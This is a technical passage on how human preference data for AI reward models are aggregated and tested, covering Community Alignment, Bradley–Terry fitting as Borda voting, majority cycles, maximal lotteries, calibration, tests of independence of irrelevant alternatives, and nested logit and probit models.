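Even a model that allows opposite tastes needs slates in which people can express them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment, tested whether ordinary slates let them do so. Its first study surveyed 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to be nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts in their own language, from a pool of 60 everyday requests such as help with writing or travel, and picked one of four responses to each.

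The researchers had prepared three of the responses by hand. Two represented opposite ends of a known dimension of values, and one was balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing individual autonomy ("self-expression"). A pick scored 0 for one end, 1 for the other, and 0.5 for the balanced response. A person's score was the average over their picks, excluding picks of the default Llama answer.

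In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced position but spread widely around it, with a substantial proportion in each of the four combinations of values. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o classified the answers by comparing them with the balanced response. It was right 80–91% of the time on the hand-written responses. In English, almost all of the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

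The English responses matched 41% of human preference scores, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. This figure measures how much of the human range the models covered. It doesn't show how many people liked the models' answers, since people never saw most of them. The comparison also depends on the AI judge using the scale in the same way as the researchers did for people's picks.

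A slate sampled from one model is also narrow. When the researchers drew four answers independently from the same model, only 15% of slates contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one, averaged over models. When they instead asked a model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named none of the values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer in a slate makes similar ones less likely.

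To see whether the difference mattered for training, the researchers built three preference datasets from the PRISM prompts, using independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and Llama's deliberately varied slates. They tried to steer two Llama models towards each of the four values with four methods, including DPO. Models trained on either set of independently sampled responses beat the originals barely more often than chance, while those trained on the varied slates won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o made all the choices, picking the response closer to the target value, and also judged the results. The test therefore shows what a training method can learn from each kind of slate when the chooser's preference is known, but not how much more a developer would learn from people.

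The result follows from the estimation formula, in which each recorded choice changes a feature's weight by the feature's value in the chosen response minus the value the model expected. If all four responses have the same value, that difference is zero whichever one the person picks. A religious person who sees four secular condolence messages can choose the warmest or the shortest, but that choice gives information only about warmth or length, not about how much they value religious content. Choices can reveal utilities only for features that vary within a slate, and sampling more people cannot make up for missing variation.

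Community Alignment, which was collected using varied slates, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. For the opening prompt of each conversation, three of the four responses came from varied sampling and one was a default Llama answer. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people chose from the same slate, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. Researchers can use this overlap to see how opinions divide on a prompt, and the many choices per annotator to tell lasting differences in taste from noise.

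### The fitted utility as a vote

When people disagree, fitting one utility per response acts as a voting rule. Expected and observed wins are equal at the maximum of the likelihood, so if every pair is equally common in the data and each response has its own utility, then for each response $y$

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ beats } z) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_y-u_z)}}$$

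The right-hand side rises with $u_y$, so the fit ranks responses by average win rate, the Borda count described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for preferences with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. DPO has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO changes how training represents the utility but adds no theory of whose preferences count.

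The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with that response's percentile among all the responses. A response therefore gains a lot by moving from the middle of someone's list to near the top, but little more by becoming their overwhelming favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over intense support. The usual criticism is that it rewards bland responses and penalises distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It also gives annotators a reason to misreport, because someone who wants A to beat B can help A by ranking B below responses they consider worse than B.

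Hidden context can also come from the instructions. HH-RLHF annotators chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. The team also trained models that estimated a mean and a variance for each response's utility. In these models, the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in utility in the separate parts but only 53% in the combined data. This suggests that an analyst can detect mixed criteria without a record of which question each annotator answered.

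The Borda result doesn't carry over fully to practical reward models, which compute all utilities from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that such a model can score one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. Changing the parameters to correct that error would worsen the fit to many other comparisons.

Some developers take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair before fitting the model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win. In an experiment on reducing toxic output, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that keeping every human rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158 and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Keeping only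 unanimous ratings may have done worse partly because it left less training data.

### Majority cycles and lotteries

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent. In an example from *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), three people rank three responses from best to worst as $a, b, c$; $b, c, a$; and $c, a, b$. Two of the three prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities.

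It is unclear how common such cycles are among AI responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each person's ranking is completely random, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Real readers agree on a lot, such as ranking gibberish last, so this assumption probably overstates the risk of a cycle.

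The fitted utilities turn a cycle of majority preferences into a ranking by averaging. In an earlier example, 30% of people ranked three responses in the order A, B, C, 30% in the order C, A, B, and 40% in the order B, C, A. If everyone always chooses by their own ranking, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives utilities of about 0.13 for B, 0 for C and −0.13 for A. The model then predicts that 57% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

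The maximal lottery described earlier spreads probability over all three responses instead. Each response's share is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. A beats B by 20 points, and the other two margins are 40 points each, so A and B get 0.4 each and C gets 0.2. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced in 2023, aims at such a lottery by training a language model to win pairwise comparisons against versions of itself.

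Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested one of these lottery methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 synthetic choices drawn from their example with red, blue and green. Standard training made the model almost always answer red, while the lottery method made it almost always answer blue, the majority's favourite. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time. Both methods behaved as the theory predicts in this setting, which had only three possible answers.

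There is also an argument from average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a common sensitivity $\eta$. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average that a method delivers, and look for the population where this ratio is worst. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

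$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is 2.53 when $\eta = 5$. On some population, then, any method would deliver only about 39% of the attainable average. Maximal lotteries achieve this limit for large $\eta$. The Borda count's worst ratio is at least about twice as large, and once a limit on departures from the starting model applies, the worst ratio for standard training can grow exponentially with $\eta$. These are guarantees against the worst imaginable population, and say little about losses in a typical one.

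Lotteries also have drawbacks. Like the fitted utility, they ignore intensity, so in the 60/40 example the lottery would always give A. The 40% who strongly prefer B would never get it, whereas a penalised fit with a gap of 0.14 leaves B some probability. In a cycle, two users who type the same prompt may get different answers by chance. Adding a paraphrase can also change the lottery sharply, as in the earlier example with a 50.1% majority.

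### Two conditions called IIA

Papers on AI training use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different conditions. In Luce's version, used so far, the odds of people choosing one response over another stay the same whatever else is in the slate. This describes how people choose, so data can refute it. The version in voting theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous, is a requirement for a rule that combines preferences. The rule must rank A against B using only how people rank those two, regardless of what they think of C. Whether it does so is a mathematical property of the rule, established by proof rather than data.

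The fitted Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's version of IIA but violates Arrow's. With the utilities fixed, the predicted odds between two responses don't depend on a third. But the utilities come from average win rates, which depend on every response in the dataset. In the colour example, adding green reversed the order of blue and red, though nobody's opinion of either had changed. A developer who reads that the logit "assumes IIA" could wrongly conclude that adding a response can't change how the others are ranked.

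Arrow proved that no non-dictatorial rule for ranking three or more options can meet his condition along with a few other mild ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries partly because they satisfy a probabilistic version of his conditions. In their colour experiment, the lottery method chose blue with or without green. But this was an easy case, because blue had a majority against both other colours. In the cycle above, the lottery gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each, and if C is removed it always picks A. C doesn't affect the majority between A and B, as the condition requires, but the chance that a user gets A still depends on whether C is included.

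### When one utility is a fair compromise

A developer who has to ship one model for everybody must combine their preferences somehow, and a single utility is often a reasonable way to do it. If disagreements are small compared with the noise in each person's choices, the fitted gap is close to the average gap, as the first row of the opening table shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with larger disagreements, the fit ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on its shape. Differences that resemble ordinary random error meet these conditions. The conditions fail when one response divides people much more than another, or when the same people like several of the responses.

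PRISM-X offers some evidence from human choices. In its opening round, people picked responses from a model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences more often than those from the general-purpose model. This gain was about two thirds as large as the gain from individual tuning, even though the participants came from many countries. The result covers conversations that people chose to have, and the average could hide a few topics on which pooling served some people badly.

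Average utility may also not be the right goal. Maximising it would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A rule that limits how much the strength of any one person's preferences counts gives some protection, and a response that most people find acceptable may be the best choice for a general audience.

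The compromise is hardest to defend when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, as in the Pell Grant example. In such cases, the developer often doesn't need a compromise. If a student mentions in the prompt that their family has a low income, the reward model can give the grant information a high utility for that prompt and a low one for others. This works only if the training data include such prompts and low-income students made some of the choices.

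## How can one test whether the model fits a given dataset?

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, but its probabilities can still be wrong when accuracy is high, as with the image scores described earlier. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them, but their results against other opponents imply only 60.3%.

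Predictions of 60.3% and 64.7% are equally accurate, because both favor the larger model in every vote, but their likelihoods differ. The average log-likelihood per vote is only 0.004 higher at 64.7%, but this adds up over 7,797 votes. If we treat the 60.3% as exact, the likelihood-ratio statistic is about 64, a value that would almost never arise by chance.

The multinomial logit can fit pairwise choices perfectly and still fail on larger slates, as the flipped Gumbel example showed. Testing it on larger slates requires data on choices from those slates.

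### Calibration and new kinds of slate

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among comparisons where it gives one response a 70% chance, people should choose that response about 70% of the time. Analysts can summarise calibration by fitting a logistic curve to held-out choices, using the predicted utility gap as the only feature. A slope of 1 means the gaps are the right size on average, and a slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to even.

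On held-out Arena votes between models from the same lab, Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 1.09, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.14. A predicted log-odds gap of 0.5 should therefore be about 0.545, which raises the win probability from 62.2% to 63.3%. This error is small for most purposes, but it matters more to a lab testing whether a new version is better than the old one, since the two are often close.

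Analysts should check calibration on held-out data. If every response has its own utility, the calibration slope on the training data is always 1, because the fitted utilities already maximize the likelihood and rescaling them cannot raise it. Analysts should also check groups of comparisons separately, since errors in opposite directions can cancel when the groups are combined. Useful groups include pairs sampled from the same model, pairs of responses with very different lengths, and pairs judged by different sets of annotators.

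The choice of held-out data determines which assumption the check tests. Bakshi and colleagues held out a random fifth of the votes, then a fifth of the model pairs, and then the latest votes. When votes are held out at random, the training data still include other votes on the same pairs. Holding out whole pairs tests whether utility gaps add up, which Arena's ranking relies on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry model ranks two models that were never compared directly by using their results against others. Holding out the latest votes tests whether the estimates still hold when the users and their prompts have changed.

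To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the analyst can fit utilities to choices between pairs of responses and use them to predict choices from slates of three or four. People may choose less consistently from longer slates, so the analyst should multiply all the utilities by one factor, estimated on a separate part of the data. If the rescaled utilities still predict poorly, a general increase in noise does not explain why.

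When several people choose from the same slate of responses, their choices show how accurate a prediction could be. In Community Alignment, one can compare a reward model's probabilities with the choices on slates that at least ten people saw, although ten choices give only a rough estimate for one prompt.

### A test with two slates

Suppose 100 people choose among responses A, B and C, and another 100 choose between A and B. The multinomial logit must use the same weights for both slates. If C has a weight of 1, then at the maximum of the likelihood the expected picks of C equal the observed 20:

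$$\frac{100}{v_A+v_B+1}=20$$

The weights of A and B therefore add up to 4. People picked A 100 times across the two slates, which gives

$$100\,\frac{v_A}{5}+100\,\frac{v_A}{4}=100$$

so $v_A$ is 2.22 and $v_B$ is 1.78. The table compares the fitted model with the choices.

| Slate | | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Observed | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| | Predicted | 44.4 | 35.6 | 20 |
| A and B | Observed | 50 | 50 | – |
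| | Predicted | 55.6 | 44.4 | – |

The likelihood-ratio statistic compares this fit with one that reproduces every share exactly. For observed counts $O$ and predicted counts $E$, it is

$$G = 2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E} = 2\,(5.89-5.10+0-5.27+5.89)=2.83$$

The two slates have three shares that can vary freely, two in the first and one in the second, and the model has two free utilities, which leaves one degree of freedom. If the logit were true, a statistic of at least 2.83 would occur about 9% of the time, so the test does not reject the logit at the usual 5% threshold.

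With four times as many people and the same shares, the statistic is four times as large, 11.3, and the p-value falls below 0.001. The violation is the same size in both cases, since the odds of A against B are still 1.67 in the slate of three and 1 in the pair.

The smaller sample is therefore weak evidence that the logit fits. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two odds runs from 0.92 to 3.03, so the data are compatible with both no change and a threefold change. If the true shares are the ones in the table, a test rejects the logit about 39% of the time with 100 people per slate, 80% with about 280, and 92% with 400. Detecting a 10% change in the odds takes about 7,800 people per slate when A and B are equally popular and C takes 20% of the picks.

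In very large datasets, a trivial misfit can be statistically significant, so analysts should report the size of the change in the odds along with the p-value.

Even if a test rejected the logit, another random utility model could still fit the data. In this example, A keeps 50% of the picks when C joins, so all of C's picks come from B's share. A population in which 50% like A best, 30% like B best, and 20% like C best and B second would produce these shares.

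The PRISM dataset allows this kind of test with human choices because the models for each slate were drawn at random. Bakshi and colleagues used 7,990 opening turns in which people rated two to four responses, and counted the top-rated response as the choice. They measured the odds of people choosing an outside model's response over a given model's response, and compared those odds between slates that also included a close relative of the given model and slates that did not.

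If near-duplicates split the vote, including the relative should raise the outsider's odds. The log-odds rose by 0.17 when the relative was another version of the same model (95% interval −0.06 to 0.39), fell by 0.03 when it was another size, and rose by 0.04 when it was another model from the same lab. None of these changes is clearly different from zero. For one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, the log-odds rose by 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69), which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. These results compare models across many prompts, so they don't show how the odds between two particular texts would change.

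### Removing an option and refitting

Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test in 1984 that creates the smaller slates from the original records. The analyst fits the logit to all the data, then removes one option from every slate, drops the records in which people chose it, and fits again. Under IIA both fits estimate the same utilities. If $\hat\theta_F$ and $\hat\theta_R$ are the estimates from the full and reduced data, and $V_F$ and $V_R$ are their estimated covariance matrices, the statistic is

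$$H = (\hat\theta_R-\hat\theta_F)^{\top}\,\big[V_R-V_F\big]^{-1}\,(\hat\theta_R-\hat\theta_F)$$

In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution if IIA holds.

Removing a response and re-estimating the model can test its fit only if the slates vary or utilities depend on shared features. Suppose people choose from a single slate and pick A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. Removing C leaves 50 and 30, so the estimated odds of A against B are 5 to 3 with or without C, whatever people would have chosen if C had not been offered. If the model fits and utilities depend on a shared feature such as length, the estimated weight on length should not change much when the analyst removes the longest response from every slate.

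Applying the test to the 200 choices in the worked example shows how unstable it can be.

| Option removed | Gap compared | All data | After removal | $H$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A minus B | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0/0 | – |
| B | A minus C | 0.799 | 0.916 | 4.54 | 0.03 |
| A | B minus C | 0.575 | 0.405 | 2.08 | 0.15 |

Removing B leads to rejecting the logit at the 5% level, removing A does not, and removing C gives no answer. The result is unstable because the test divides by the difference between two estimated variances. When B is removed, these variances are 0.0700 and 0.0669, so a small error in either can change the result a lot.

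The difference can even be negative. Suppose the slate of three had split 70, 10 and 20 and the pair 50 and 50. The odds of A against B would have changed from 7:1 to 1:1, and the likelihood-ratio statistic would be 30. But removing B would give a statistic of about −75, which many analysts would take to mean that IIA holds. In simulations published in 2007, Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long found that tests based on removing an option had unreliable error rates, and judged them unsatisfactory for applied work. If a dataset contains slates of different composition, the likelihood-ratio test is a better choice.

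### When one person makes many choices

The p-values above assume that each choice comes from a different person. If each annotator makes 20 choices, all from one type of slate, and these have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the shares is larger by a factor of

$$1+(20-1)\times 0.1 = 2.9$$

Dividing the statistic of 11.3 by 2.9 gives 3.9, and the p-value rises from below 0.001 to about 0.05.

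Cluster-robust standard errors correct for this without assuming a particular correlation. The analyst adds up the gradient contributions from each annotator, $g_a$, and uses these totals to estimate the variance:

$$V = I^{-1}\Big(\sum_a g_a g_a^{\top}\Big)I^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood. Another method is to draw whole annotators at random with replacement, refit the model and repeat this many times. Both methods need at least several dozen annotators to be reliable. Choices on the same prompt are also correlated, so an analyst who wants to generalise to new prompts should resample prompts as well.

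Bakshi and colleagues found that the Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 varied 1.71 times as much around the fitted model as independent votes should. Dividing by this factor reduced one of their likelihood-ratio statistics from 177.6 to 104, which was still overwhelming evidence of misfit. They also resampled voters, model pairs and whole families of models. Resampling families gave the widest intervals, which are the relevant ones for claims about untested models.

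Showing every annotator both types of slate, on different prompts, reduces the problem because a lasting taste for short answers then affects both types and largely cancels in the comparison. Finding out whether individuals violate IIA or only their pooled choices do still requires repeated choices from each person.

### Cycles in pair data

Tests on pair data use the condition given earlier, that the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C by 60 to 40 each time. Each log-odds is 0.405, and the sum around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is

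$$0.405+0.405-0.405 = 0.405$$

We can split the results into a ranking part and a cyclic part. In log-odds, the ranking part puts A above B by 0.270, B above C by 0.270 and A above C by 0.541. The cyclic part is the remaining 0.135 in favour of each of A over B, B over C and C over A. It accounts for one ninth of the sum of the squared log-odds. There is no majority cycle, since most people prefer A to each of the others, but the Bradley–Terry model still cannot fit the data. Under that model, the results for A against B and B against C imply that 69% should prefer A to C.

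With 100 comparisons per pair, the cyclic sum has a standard error of 0.354, so a value of 0.405 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per pair, the standard error is 0.112, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the same value.

The number of independent checks equals the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus one. It is zero if the comparisons form a chain or a tree, and Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests cannot detect misfit then. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they do not allow such a test on individual responses. Arena allows one because it compares a limited number of models many times, but it then treats each model as having the same utility across all prompts.

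*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* applied a cyclic test to 57,477 human comparisons from Arena. It excluded ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which gave 43 independent checks. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Some of this must be sampling noise, so the study simulated 2,000 datasets from a fitted Bradley–Terry model with the same number of votes for each pair. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the datasets had a share as high as the real one. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom, with a simulated p-value of 0.007.

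The misfit is statistically clear but small. After a correction for noise, it is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in the win probability when the odds are near even. Counting ties as half wins raised the p-value to 0.06. The cause is uncertain because the votes pool different people and prompts, and pooling alone can produce cycles.

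Older tests count how many trios have a majority cycle, which ignores how large each violation is. In Singh and Davidov's simulations with 30 items and two cyclic trios, the classic Kendall–Smith count detected the misfit 7.8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Their own test, which adds up squared differences from the best-fitting ranking, detected it 81.8% of the time. The simulations used numerical scores, so the method suits graded comparisons, such as those on HelpSteer3-Preference's six-step scale, better than simple picks. Singh and Davidov sketch a Bradley–Terry version but consider its extension to large, sparse data unsatisfactory. On real data from nine basketball seasons, they found significant misfit in every season.

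*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) estimates the ranking and cyclic parts, with uncertainty for each. It also estimates the probability that a consistent ranking exists, and applies the method to dominance contests between animals. Another approach is to compare the Bradley–Terry model's predictions with those of a model that allows cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) does this for the video game StarCraft II. Under its best predictive model, over 70% of trios broke transitivity. Neither study used choices between AI responses.

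A test for a specific violation can be more powerful than a general test if it targets the right violation. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations, a test that targeted the cyclic trios detected the misfit 71% of the time, compared with 37% for their general test. In another case, with stronger cycles, they aimed the specific test at the wrong trios, and it detected the misfit only 35% of the time, while the general test almost always detected it.

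Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million Arena votes to test their suspicion that people separate similar models more sharply than one score per model allows, as He and Natenzon's model of pairwise choice would suggest. They multiplied the utility gap between two models by a factor that depended on how the models were related. Relative to unrelated models, the factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Newer votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wider intervals. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a factor of 0.99, so launch timing does not seem to explain the pattern.

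Correcting for these factors hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The factors cannot be applied directly to reward models, which score individual responses. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in human comparisons of summaries from 2020 and judged the results inconclusive.

A non-significant test for cycles doesn't prove that a consistent ranking exists. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead takes inconsistent majority preferences as the null hypothesis. The test finds the three options whose preferences would need the smallest change to violate transitivity, and accepts a consistent ranking only if even that change is implausible. At the 5% level, this requires a statistic above 4.23.

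In the 60-to-40 example, the statistic is 4.03 with 100 comparisons per pair, slightly too low to confirm a ranking. With 1,000 it is 40.3, which is high enough to confirm that majorities rank the responses consistently, but the larger dataset also rejects the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who needs only the order could still use the data, but one who needs the probabilities should not rely on the fitted logit. Toyoda has tried the method only in simulations with the same number of comparisons for every pair.

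### An experiment with a third response

An experiment could test IIA directly for AI responses. For each prompt, researchers would choose two responses, A and B, that people pick about equally often. They would then randomly assign each participant to see the pair alone or with one of three additions: a paraphrase of B, a version of B with an obvious flaw, or an unrelated response that ties with A and B in separate pairwise comparisons. The table gives the predicted percentages for A, B and the third response. The figures for context effects are illustrative because those theories predict the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

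| Third response | Multinomial logit | Any random utility model | Context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Paraphrase of B | 33, 33, 33 | None above 50; 50, 25, 25 if people treat B and its paraphrase as one answer | 44, 28, 28 if two similar answers make that type seem normal |
| Flawed version of B, picked by 2% | 49, 49, 2 | A and B each between 48 and 50 | 42, 56, 2 (attraction effect) |
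| Unrelated, equally popular | 33, 33, 33 | None above 50 | No predicted direction |

The clearest test of the logit compares the slate containing the paraphrase with the slate containing the unrelated response, because the logit predicts the same shares for both. Both slates contain three responses, so the extra reading cannot explain a difference between them. If people treat the paraphrases as one answer, the odds of A against B will be 2 in one condition and 1 in the other, and about 200 choices per condition would detect this difference 80% of the time. Adding the flawed response tests all random utility models at once, because none of them allows B's share to rise above 50%. Detecting a rise to 56% takes about 1,100 choices per condition, and detecting a rise to 53% takes about 4,400. These sample sizes assume one choice per person.

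Researchers should first confirm in separate pairwise comparisons that people are indifferent between B and its paraphrase, that almost everyone prefers B to the flawed version, and that opinion is split between the flawed version and A. They should randomize the order of the responses on the screen and allow participants to reject all of them.

The analysis should compare odds within each prompt before averaging. Bakshi and colleagues showed why in an experiment where four AI judges made 138,400 judgments. The third response was either closely related to one of the other two or unrelated but of similar strength. Pooled over prompts, a related third response raised the log-odds of the response outside the related pair by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16), compared with an unrelated one. Within prompts, the increase was only 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). Related models tend to do well on the same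 prompts, so part of the pooled effect may come from mixing prompts rather than from how the judges chose.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* offers a useful template, although the chooser was Jev, an AI decision model, rather than a person. Before collecting the data, the researchers fixed the items, the added labels, the analysis code and the rule for each conclusion. They showed every added label in every position. They also ran each set of options twice to measure how much Jev's answers varied when nothing had changed.

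They subtracted this variation from the squared change in the log-odds. Suppose adding a label changes the log-odds by 0.3, and repeated runs differ by 0.2 for each of the two sets. The corrected squared change is then

$$0.3^2-\frac{0.2^2+0.2^2}{2}=0.05$$

which corresponds to a change of about 0.22. The correction is valid on average over many items, though it can be negative for a single one.

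The rules also required positive evidence for IIA. The paraphrase test supported the logit only if the 90% interval for the change in log-odds lay entirely within 0.10 of zero, so a noisy result could not count as support. Jev failed this test. When a paraphrase of the wrong label was added to the options, the right label's average probability went from 0.656 to 0.640, while the logit predicted a fall to about 0.49. The paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, so Jev did not treat those labels as fully interchangeable either.

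The whole study took 299,463 calls to Jev, and the main run cost $6.79. A study with people would have far fewer choices, and participants would notice if they saw the same three responses in all six orders. Researchers would have to vary the order between participants and estimate the noise from fewer repeated slates, shown far enough apart that people are unlikely to remember their first answer.

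## Which other choice models can be used, and what do they cost?

A developer whose data fail one of these tests can replace the multinomial logit with a model that drops the failed assumption. Each alternative drops a different assumption and requires more data, computing or judgement from the analyst. For AI responses, independent noise is often the least believable assumption, and the nested logit relaxes it with fairly little extra work.

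### Nested logit: groups of similar responses

To use a nested logit, the analyst sorts the responses in each slate into groups, or nests. Responses in one nest share part of their noise, so a reader who likes one of them tends to like the others too. Each nest $B$ gets a weight,

$$W_B = \Big(\sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}$$

and the probability of picking response $i$ from nest $B$ is

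$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{W_B}{\sum_C W_C}\cdot\frac{e^{u_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/\lambda}}$$

The first factor is the probability that the pick comes from nest $B$, and its denominator sums the weights of all nests in the slate. The second is the probability of picking $i$ given that the pick comes from $B$. The similarity parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the noise terms of two responses in the same nest have correlation $1-\lambda^2$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the formula becomes the multinomial logit.

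Suppose three responses all have utility 0, and the first two are near-duplicates that share a nest. The nest has weight $2^\lambda$ and the third response has weight 1, so people pick the third with probability $1/(1+2^\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight of the nest | Each near-duplicate | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

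The last row is the sensible answer for the red and blue buses.

Nested logit also works when the whole majority picks the slightly better of two paraphrases, a case where the simpler correction of dividing each response's weight by its number of versions fails. When $\lambda$ is small, a small gap in utility gives the better paraphrase nearly all of the nest's picks, and the nest's weight is close to that of its best member alone. The model can therefore fit both the 30, 30, 40 split and the 60, 0, 40 split with the right odds between the two answers.

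When the slate is two near-duplicates, the formula divides their utility gap by $\lambda$, so the same gap produces a stronger preference between similar responses than between different ones. In the earlier spelling-mistake example, 95% of people preferred the corrected answer to the flawed one, and 55% preferred the flawed one to a brief answer. With $\lambda = 0.03$, the model fits both figures and predicts that 57% would prefer the corrected answer to the brief one, whereas the logit predicted 96%.

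Human data allow a rough check of the same relation. Bakshi and colleagues found that utility gaps between versions of one AI model were 1.37 times as large in Arena votes as a single score per model implies, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1/1.37, or 0.73. If two versions are equally good, adding one to a slate that contains the other should raise a third, unrelated model's log-odds against either version by $(1-0.73)\ln 2$, or 0.19, more than adding another unrelated model would. The estimate from PRISM was 0.17, but its interval included zero.

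The main drawback of nested logit is that the analyst has to supply the grouping. A response may resemble one neighbour in content and another in tone, but in the basic model it can belong to only one nest. The log-likelihood is no longer concave in the utilities and $\lambda$ together, so the fit may stop at a local maximum. Because nested logit is still a random utility model, it cannot reproduce an attraction effect.

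### Multinomial probit: any pattern of similarity

The multinomial probit replaces Gumbel noise with normal noise and allows any correlation between any two responses, so it needs no nests. Its choice probabilities have no simple formula for slates of three or more, so analysts usually simulate the noise many times and count how often each response has the highest utility.

The probit has many more unknowns than the logit. For $K$ responses there are $K-1$ utility gaps, as in the logit, plus

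$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}-1$$

free variances and covariances, once the analyst fixes the scale. Four responses need 8 numbers in total and ten need 53, compared with 3 and 9 for the logit. Since almost every prompt brings new responses, nobody can estimate a separate set for each slate. In practice the analyst would have to make the correlation depend on measured similarity, such as distance between embeddings, which brings back the judgement about what counts as similar.

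Choices from pairs alone cannot settle these numbers. In a pair, the probability of picking $i$ over $j$ depends only on

$$\frac{u_i-u_j}{s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms. A large gap with a lot of noise looks the same as a small gap with little. Three responses give three pairwise shares, but the probit has four unknowns. With $K$ responses, there are always $K-2$ more unknowns than shares.

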